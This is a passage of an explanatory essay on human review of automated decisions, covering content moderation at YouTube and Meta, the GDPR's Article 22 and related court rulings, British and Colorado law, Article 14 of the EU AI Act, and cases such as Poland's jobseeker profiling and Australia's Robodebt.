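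Human reviewers had spared YouTube from having to choose between removing too many videos and removing too few. Suppose 100 videos are flagged and 70 of them break the rules. Without reviewers, the company can remove all 100, including 30 harmless ones, or leave them all up, including the 70 that break the rules. Reviewers who judge nine in ten correctly would make only ten mistakes.

We can't tell from the appeals how many removals were wrong, either. If the people who decided the appeals were right, YouTube wrongly removed at least 161,000 videos in the second quarter. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 5.6 million. The true number must be well below that, since uploaders who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. But many uploaders with good grounds don't appeal either, and without a strike against their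 channel they had less reason than usual to do so. Appeals also don't cover harmful videos that stayed up, which is the error YouTube was trying to avoid.

The best evidence that the reviewers did something useful comes from YouTube's August post. YouTube said that in normal times, reviewers looked at millions of machine-flagged videos each quarter and found that they broke no rules. If "millions" means at least two million, then in a quarter with 6.1 million removals the reviewers were rejecting at least a quarter of the machine's flags. People who overrule the software that often are not rubber-stamping, though the figure doesn't show how many of their decisions were right. The figure also fits the expectation that a person helps most where the machine is often wrong.

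### What threshold review misses

Threshold review is the usual way to get this benefit without checking everything. Suppose a platform must decide whether each of a million items breaks its rules. The software decides 900,000 of them with high confidence and gets 1% wrong. It is unsure about the other 100,000 and would get 20% of those wrong, so it sends them to reviewers, who catch 80% of the errors.

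| | Items | Software's errors | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, no review | 900,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Low confidence, reviewed | 100,000 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 16,000 | 13,000 |

By checking a tenth of the items, the reviewers remove more than half of the errors. About 69% of the remaining errors are in items that no person checked. The software is far more accurate on those items, but there are so many of them that they still contain most of the remaining errors.

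The obvious remedy is to send reviewers more of the confident decisions, but at a 1% error rate that can backfire, as it did for the bank. If these reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct decisions, another 100,000 items would bring 800 corrections and 1,980 new errors. An extra batch is worth sending only if the software gets more than about 2.4% of it wrong. (The same 2% would add 1,600 errors to the doubtful pile, which the table leaves out.)

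A random sample is more useful. If reviewers carefully check 5,000 of the confident decisions, they will find about 50 errors. Correcting those leaves nearly all of the 9,000 in place, but the platform learns roughly how many errors there are and what kinds they are. Without a sample, it finds out about its confident errors only when somebody complains.

### Who decides now

The trend towards automation continued after the temporary arrangement of 2020 ended. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) conceded, six years after their demands, that automation was permanent. Software first flagged 97% of the videos that YouTube removed in the 2024 quarter, up from 81% in 2018, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. People still do a large part of the work. YouTube had the equivalent of more than 8,600 full-time moderators worldwide in June 2025, and a software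 flag is often only the start of a review.

YouTube now describes its system as a form of threshold review. Software may act alone when it is highly confident that a video breaks the rules, but in most cases it flags the video for a trained reviewer, who decides before YouTube takes any action. How well this works depends on how often the confident decisions are wrong, which YouTube's figures don't show. The European Commission explains that EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. In its 2025 EU report, Google responded for YouTube with an estimate that 0.14–0.15% of views in the second quarter went to rule-breaking videos. This measures what YouTube failed to remove in time and does not count videos removed by mistake.

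The same report does give an accuracy figure for Google Maps, where people rechecked a random sample of users' reviews, photos and other contributions and found that the software had decided 88% of them correctly. Accuracy was 93% in English but 72% in Maltese. Elsewhere Google relied on reversals, and human review overturned only 0.17% of its fully automated decisions on advertisements. The products differ, so comparing these figures isn't a fair way to measure how many errors appeals miss, but the reversal rate can be low even when the error rate is high if few people ask for a review.

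Human reviewers also cover languages unevenly. YouTube listed 3,198 people who moderate in English, three in Irish and none in Maltese. It counted only moderators who had reviewed at least ten videos in the language, and moderators can use translation tools, but a doubtful video in Maltese may well reach someone who can't understand it without them.

Appeals matter more under threshold review than they did when a person checked most flags, because if software removes something automatically at a high confidence score, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at it. YouTube says that a person reviews every appeal, and its support team repeated this in November 2025. But PPC Land reported that creators were getting rejections within minutes, and Search Engine Journal found similar accounts on X and Reddit. A reviewer can reject an obvious spam channel in a few minutes and send a template,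 so speed alone doesn't prove that software decided. YouTube then re-examined hundreds of complaints and upheld the vast majority of its decisions, though this was a review of its own work. According to PPC Land, YouTube did confirm that once someone loses an appeal over a closed channel, any further appeal gets an automatic reply and no review.

Copyright claims follow a separate procedure, and a case from October 2026 suggests that it can run entirely without a person. Media Nov Records, which sells a tool for filing copyright claims automatically, claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube's automated system took the video down, gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim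 within minutes of an email from a reporter at the technology site 404 Media. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show why an automated appeal is a poor check on an automated decision. If the same software reviews the appeal using the same information, it will probably reach the same decision.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, but so far this has helped YouTube's users very little. In the first half of 2025, these bodies decided 12 YouTube cases on their merits, all against the company, and Google reported that it had implemented none of the decisions. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes because YouTube sent it none of the disputed content.

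Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is moving further from human review. By June 2026, AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The company aimed to pass 90% for certain formats by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, citing the *Financial Times*). In November, employees told the *Guardian* that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and takes down posts it shouldn't (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

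Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because a system that makes fewer mistakes than people on average may still make more on satire or in languages with little training data. Meta's results are a good reason to let AI decide ordinary cases, but to justify removing people from the hard ones, Meta would need to publish the same comparison for those cases alone.

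## European, British and Colorado law on when human involvement counts

YouTube and Meta have been fairly free to choose which posts a person reviews. Banks and employers in Europe have less choice, because data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. How much this protects people depends on what a human must do for a decision to no longer count as fully automated.

### What Article 22 restricts

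Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

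A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) cites the preamble to show that these include human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

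A bank that automates its loan refusals and reviews them on request might rely on Article 22's contract exception if it can show that automation is necessary. A bank needs no exception if a loan officer takes part in the decision, because the decision is then not "solely" automated. A literal reading would therefore let a bank avoid the restriction by paying someone to sign the refusals.

The applicant would then lose the protection of the ban, the right to human intervention and the GDPR's guarantee of an explanation of the logic involved, because all three apply only to solely automated decisions. An applicant would therefore have more rights against a bank with no loan officer than against one whose officer rubber-stamps automated decisions.

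In joint guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, EU regulators wrote that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board, through which the regulators coordinate, has kept to that standard. But guidelines don't bind courts, and the courts didn't establish until 2023, in two sets of judgments, that a person's signature counts for little.

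### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted it to delete wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret as business information. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ sued in Wiesbaden, where the court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU.

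The Wiesbaden court asked whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice ruled that it is. The GDPR uses "decision" broadly, and no person helped calculate the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore had a significant effect on OQ, even though it was the bank that formally refused the loan.

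The Court of Justice rejected a narrower reading partly because it would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, which had done the automated part. OQ also could not have got an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender generally would not have the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies whether or not the person objects. It left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

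After this ruling, a loan officer's signature does not make a decision human if the bank nearly always follows the score. Such a bank clearly "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a bank that follows the score in seven cases out of ten does too.

An officer may also agree with the score for a good reason. If the score is accurate, an officer who works through every file from scratch will usually reach the same answer, and the bank's records will look the same as if the officer had rubber-stamped it. DLA Piper similarly says that when users almost never override a system, the system may be excellent or the users may rely on it too much.

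In February 2025 the Court of Justice also ruled on what explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In case C-203/22, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how their data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

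The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a different version of the problem eight months before SCHUFA. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know what data and logic lay behind decisions about them. Uber had closed some of its drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated, because its software flagged suspicious behaviour and staff in a specialist team then examined the case before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

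The appeal court rejected it on 4 April 2023. The court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown otherwise. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation. In the Ola case, the court also counted the fraud probability score Ola calculated for each driver as an automated decision.

The Amsterdam court looked at what Uber's reviewers did, while the Court of Justice looked at how closely lenders followed SCHUFA's score. A company could fail one test and pass the other. Its reviewers might examine cases properly but give the score so much weight that it decides nearly all of them, or they might overturn many recommendations at random without examining the cases.

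In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22, for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. It therefore did not have to judge the quality of a review. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers.

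*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority also penalised Uber for not telling drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation. The authority considers that the violations have ended. The fine gives other companies a strong reason to involve a person in such decisions, but the cheapest way is to hire the kind of reviewer whose involvement the Amsterdam court found symbolic.

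### The EU amendments have not passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the cases in which a company may automate a significant decision, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to one. Companies could also use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would settle the doubt about the bank that automates its refusals, in the bank's favour. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban.

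These changes are not law. The member states, negotiating as the Council, must agree on a text with the European Parliament, and they may not want this part. An early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that negotiations with Parliament were still to come. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the package as a proposal on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

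If passed, the Commission's version would widen the exceptions but would still apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Courts would therefore still have to decide when a reviewer's involvement is real.

### Britain allows automation but defines the human

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026.

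Article 22A puts the regulators' standard into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a British bank can't argue that a loan refusal falls outside these rules just because someone signed it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

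But the consequences are milder than in the EU. Article 22B keeps a ban, with exceptions, only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. For the rest, Article 22C requires the company to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank may therefore refuse loans by machine without showing that this is necessary or that the applicant consented. Article 22D also lets a minister declare by regulation that particular kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful. Such regulations could rule out token reviews or allow them to count.

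The Act doesn't say how much time or knowledge a reviewer needs. The audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, is more specific. ICO's *Human review* recommends that reviewers have suitable qualifications, training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. It also recommends that companies log each override and the reasons for it. The toolkit suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, apparently to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Such exercises can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors, as the planted cancers did in the mammogram study.

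The ICO also recognises that reviewers can make a system worse. It wants controls against errors that "would not have existed otherwise", and a way to overturn the decisions of a "rogue human reviewer". The false override rate measures the errors that reviewers introduce. The toolkit doesn't discuss what a company should do if good reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser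 writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

The committee's standard is harder to meet than it looks because automation bias affects even well-informed reviewers. The surest way to comply is Google's 2019 remedy of hiding the output from reviewers at first. The committee can only make recommendations. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

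### Colorado presumes that a score matters

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions, including decisions about employment, even if those decisions are not solely automated. Legislators passed it in 2026 to replace an earlier AI law that had never taken effect, and it applies from 1 January 2027. It also protects job applicants who live in the state.

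The state's attorney general then had to write rules defining material influence. The August draft offered two standards, both of which let a company rebut a presumption that the software had influenced the decision. The standards differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to prepare. Crenshaw (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft went beyond the Act in several places.

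The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Rule 6.2 creates a presumption of material influence if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this, the employer needs evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes:

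- an independent review of substantial information other than the software's output;
- the time reasonably necessary to carry it out;
- the authority to carry it out, and expertise in the subject;
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

A good argument for putting the burden on the employer is that a rejected applicant cannot know how long the recruiter spent reading their CV, while the employer can keep records. The presumption is also consistent with research on automation bias. An employer can avoid it by having the recruiter decide before seeing the score, though that loses the time the software was meant to save.

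The last item in the list could encourage bad decisions, because a company worried about its legal position might welcome overrides even when they are wrong. Overriding the software is some evidence that the reviewer felt free to disagree, but it counts whether or not the reviewer was right. When the bank's model erred in only 1% of cases, most of the officer's overrides were wrong, yet any of them would count as evidence.

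An employer that can't rebut the presumption may still make the decision under the Act, but it must send a rejected applicant a disclosure within 30 days that explains the part the software played. It must also answer a request for more information within 15 days. If the applicant requests human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm and 45 to finish, and AI "may not assist" in the review. The new reviewer will probably know, however, that a colleague has already rejected the applicant.

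These requirements may not have any practical effect on 1 January. Staney notes that the rules have been adopted but are not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. A court has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but have a very different threshold. They apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European regulators' standard, and it contains no presumption that a score influenced whoever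 saw it.

### One recruiter under three laws

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants for a job and can interview ten. Software scores every applicant and shows the recruiter a ranking. In the first version, the recruiter invites the top ten without opening a CV. In the second, the recruiter sees the ranking but reads all 200 CVs before choosing whom to invite, which takes almost 17 hours at five minutes per CV.

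| | Recruiter invites the top ten unread | Recruiter sees the ranking and reads every CV |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated, so unlawful without an exception | Probably outside Article 22, unless the ranking still settles nearly every case |
| Britain, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated, but lawful with safeguards if it uses no sensitive data | Probably outside these rules |
| Colorado, Act and rules | Covered, and the employer can't rebut the presumption | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence |

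The European entries are interpretations of the statutes and judgments, because neither SCHUFA nor the Amsterdam rulings concerned recruitment. The Colorado entries follow an example in Rule 6.3, in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, holds interviews and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The manager can probably rebut it by proving that the review took place, but a manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

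Colorado's law has the broadest scope but imposes fairly light duties, mostly to explain and reconsider decisions. Article 22 covers fewer decisions but prohibits them unless an exception applies. An EU employer in the first version would need an exception, and the regulators' 2017 guidelines accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary when tens of thousands of people apply. It would be hard to argue that it is necessary for 200 applicants. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of recruitment software.

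Many recruiters probably do something in between. They might read the CVs of the top 40 applicants and never open the other 160, since they bought the software to narrow the field. A person has made the decision for those 40, but each applicant is entitled to ask about their own case, and the employer has no evidence of human review for the other 160. In Europe their rejections look solely automated, and in Colorado the employer would struggle to rebut the presumption.

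All three tests cover the conditions of the review, such as the reviewer's authority, knowledge and time, but not whether the reviewer catches errors. These conditions probably help, but they don't guarantee accuracy. The radiologists who missed planted cancers were qualified doctors with full authority over their own readings. Under these tests, a recruiter who spends 17 hours on the CVs counts as meaningfully involved even if the resulting shortlist is worse than the software's.

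## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the evidence on human overseers

Under data protection law, a court determines after the fact whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, requiring the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. It relies instead on overseers noticing when the system goes wrong and doing something about it, which much of the evidence suggests is harder than the Act implies.

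### A duty on the maker

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safeguards must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The maker can build them into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out.

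Article 14 therefore allows a bank to use a high-risk credit model with a human on the loop, if the loan officer can oversee the model effectively. The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. Having an officer sign every refusal does not make a model comply if its maker gave the officer no means of telling when it is wrong.

The maker must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the Act.

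| The overseer must be able to | What this might mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the model is weak on self-employed applicants, and noticing when refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that they will be inclined to accept a wrong recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or a place in a ranking |
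| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving a loan that the model refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting all refusals after a software fault without losing the applications |

The duty about automation bias is odd because it covers only awareness. A maker might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but a loan officer who knows all about automation bias can still accept a wrong recommendation.

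### What the user of the system must do

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. A bank that adds a loan officer to the process might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, but it must still tell applicants about the system.

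"Support" presumably includes enough time, but neither article sets a minimum. Deployers must, however, follow the maker's instructions. If the instructions said that a review takes ten minutes, a bank that allowed ninety seconds would be in breach. But a maker that wants to sell its model has little reason to write an instruction that makes the model more expensive to use.

Article 14 requires human approval for one kind of output, matches from remote biometric identification. These systems compare people's faces or other physical features, usually captured at a distance, with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and they err independently, together they catch 84%, because either can block a match. They also block more correct matches, about 4% if each wrongly rejects 2%.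 In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the gain is probably smaller.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 separately forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. But the word "solely" raises the same difficulty as in data protection law.

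### The duties start in December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The proposal was the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and, unlike the proposed changes to Article 22, it has become law. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

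*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changes the dates from which Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation does not change the wording of either article, but it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety rules protect people at least as well.

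Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still sell the same tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14, which gives it a reason not to redesign the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

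The regulation also softened a general duty on staff training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

### Green's two objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments wrote these policies without checking whether people can provide the required oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

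Green's review of the research found that people are poor at judging which recommendations are wrong, so their overrides often make results worse. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The usual remedies can fail or backfire. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

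Green cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Several of the studies that found poor oversight used members of the public, who seem more prone to automation bias than experts. The evidence supports Green's claim that governments shouldn't assume oversight works, but it doesn't rule out effective oversight.

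Green also objects that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame someone else when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make a mistake, but they hadn't chosen to adopt such an unreliable tool.

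This objection would hold even if overseers were excellent. Someone who thinks police shouldn't scan faces in the street at all would still object if an overseer corrected every false match. But a law can both require oversight and ban some uses, as the AI Act does. Green thought the list of bans in the 2021 draft was minimal.

Green proposed replacing individual oversight as the main safeguard with what he called institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. People would keep making decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm was untrustworthy, and a trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. In cases between these, an agency could combine human and algorithmic judgment only if research showed a benefit. Developers would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members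 of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's city-level model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must get the city council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. The process would be slow, and a council could approve a bad system as easily as a ministry could, but a council that had seen test results would at least know what it was approving.

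The AI Act doesn't require a public vote, and its text doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the overseer and the system together. Regulators might still interpret the word "effectively" as requiring such a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether overseers press it at the right moment.

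### Polish clerks who could say no

Poland is an example of an override that existed mainly on paper. In 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, some from registration and the rest from an interview. Clerks had to fit each person's account of their main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 set answers.

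About 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The third was for people with serious difficulties, such as a chronic disease or an addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

The software was supposed to advise clerks, who could reject its result. Early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile and someone later questioned the decision, because they could not then blame the computer.

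The clerks' employers didn't think the software was good, which is evidence against explaining the low override rate by its quality. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The national audit office found it ineffective. It also found it potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile.

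The override rate may understate the clerks' influence, though. AlgorithmWatch reported that practice varied widely between offices, and that clerks may have adjusted some decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who chooses among 22 set answers can affect the score without recording an override. So the rate is good evidence that clerks seldom used the official safeguard, but weaker evidence that the computer decided everything.

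Pressure from institutions and campaigners ended the scheme. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, went to court and obtained the scoring rules. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Court over a complaint that the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data to use, and the court ruled in 2018 that the scheme breached the constitution. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019. This supports Green's preference for institutional oversight, but the process took about five years, and the people in the third profile needed help in the meantime.

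### The Commission's own experiment

The Polish clerks had little time and worried about their supervisors. Such pressures should matter less in an experiment. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one to test whether professionals prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions, either alone or with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was "generic" and discriminated, while another was designed to be fair.

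The participants were just as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent that discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not nationality bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Some simple algebra shows why equal rates are bad news. Let $p$ now be the share of a system's recommendations that are discriminatory, $d$ the share of those that overseers reject, and $f$ the share of the other recommendations that they reject. The overall override rate is

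$$p \cdot d + (1-p) \cdot f = f + p \cdot (d-f).$$

If overseers could recognize discriminatory recommendations, $d$ would be larger than $f$, and they would override the worse system more often. Suppose that 30% of one system's recommendations are discriminatory and 10% of another's, and that overseers reject 60% of the discriminatory ones and 10% of the rest. They would override the worse system 25% of the time and the better one 15% of the time. If the override rates are equal although $p$ differs, $d$ must equal $f$, which means overseers reject good and bad recommendations equally often. By the earlier break-even formula, $f/(d+f)$, review then helps only if more than half of the recommendations are bad.

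The algebra assumes that participants treated both systems the same way, and no experiment can prove that two rates are exactly equal. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the participants were professionals. It may have a fairly innocent explanation, since a reviewer who sees a man recommended over a similar woman can't tell from that one case whether the system is biased. The bias appears only across many cases, so a manager who compares the monthly totals for men and women might find it quickly.

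### Robodebt, where the caseworkers were removed

If overseers catch so little, a government might be tempted to do without them. Australia did so with Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

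A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student would correctly report earning nothing while on benefits, but the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, caseworkers investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips, which would have cleared the student. Robodebt removed most of that work and made claimants disprove the debt themselves. The agency had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, and at its peak the scheme began about 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about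 433,000 people.

Robodebt is a strong argument for caseworkers, but a weaker one for overseers like those in Poland. The caseworkers were useful because they collected information that the software didn't have. An officer who saw only the averaged income and an "approve" button would have had no reason to object. The caseworkers' slowness also limited the damage, regardless of how many errors they caught, because an agency that needs an employee for every case can't pursue 20,000 people a week.

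The error was also in the rule itself, so a reviewer couldn't fix it case by case. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Senior officials went ahead without one. If they had been required to publish a legal justification first, as Green proposes, someone outside the government might well have spotted the problem before the first letter went out.

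### What an effective overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An overseer could have all five abilities in Article 14 and still fail to meet that definition.

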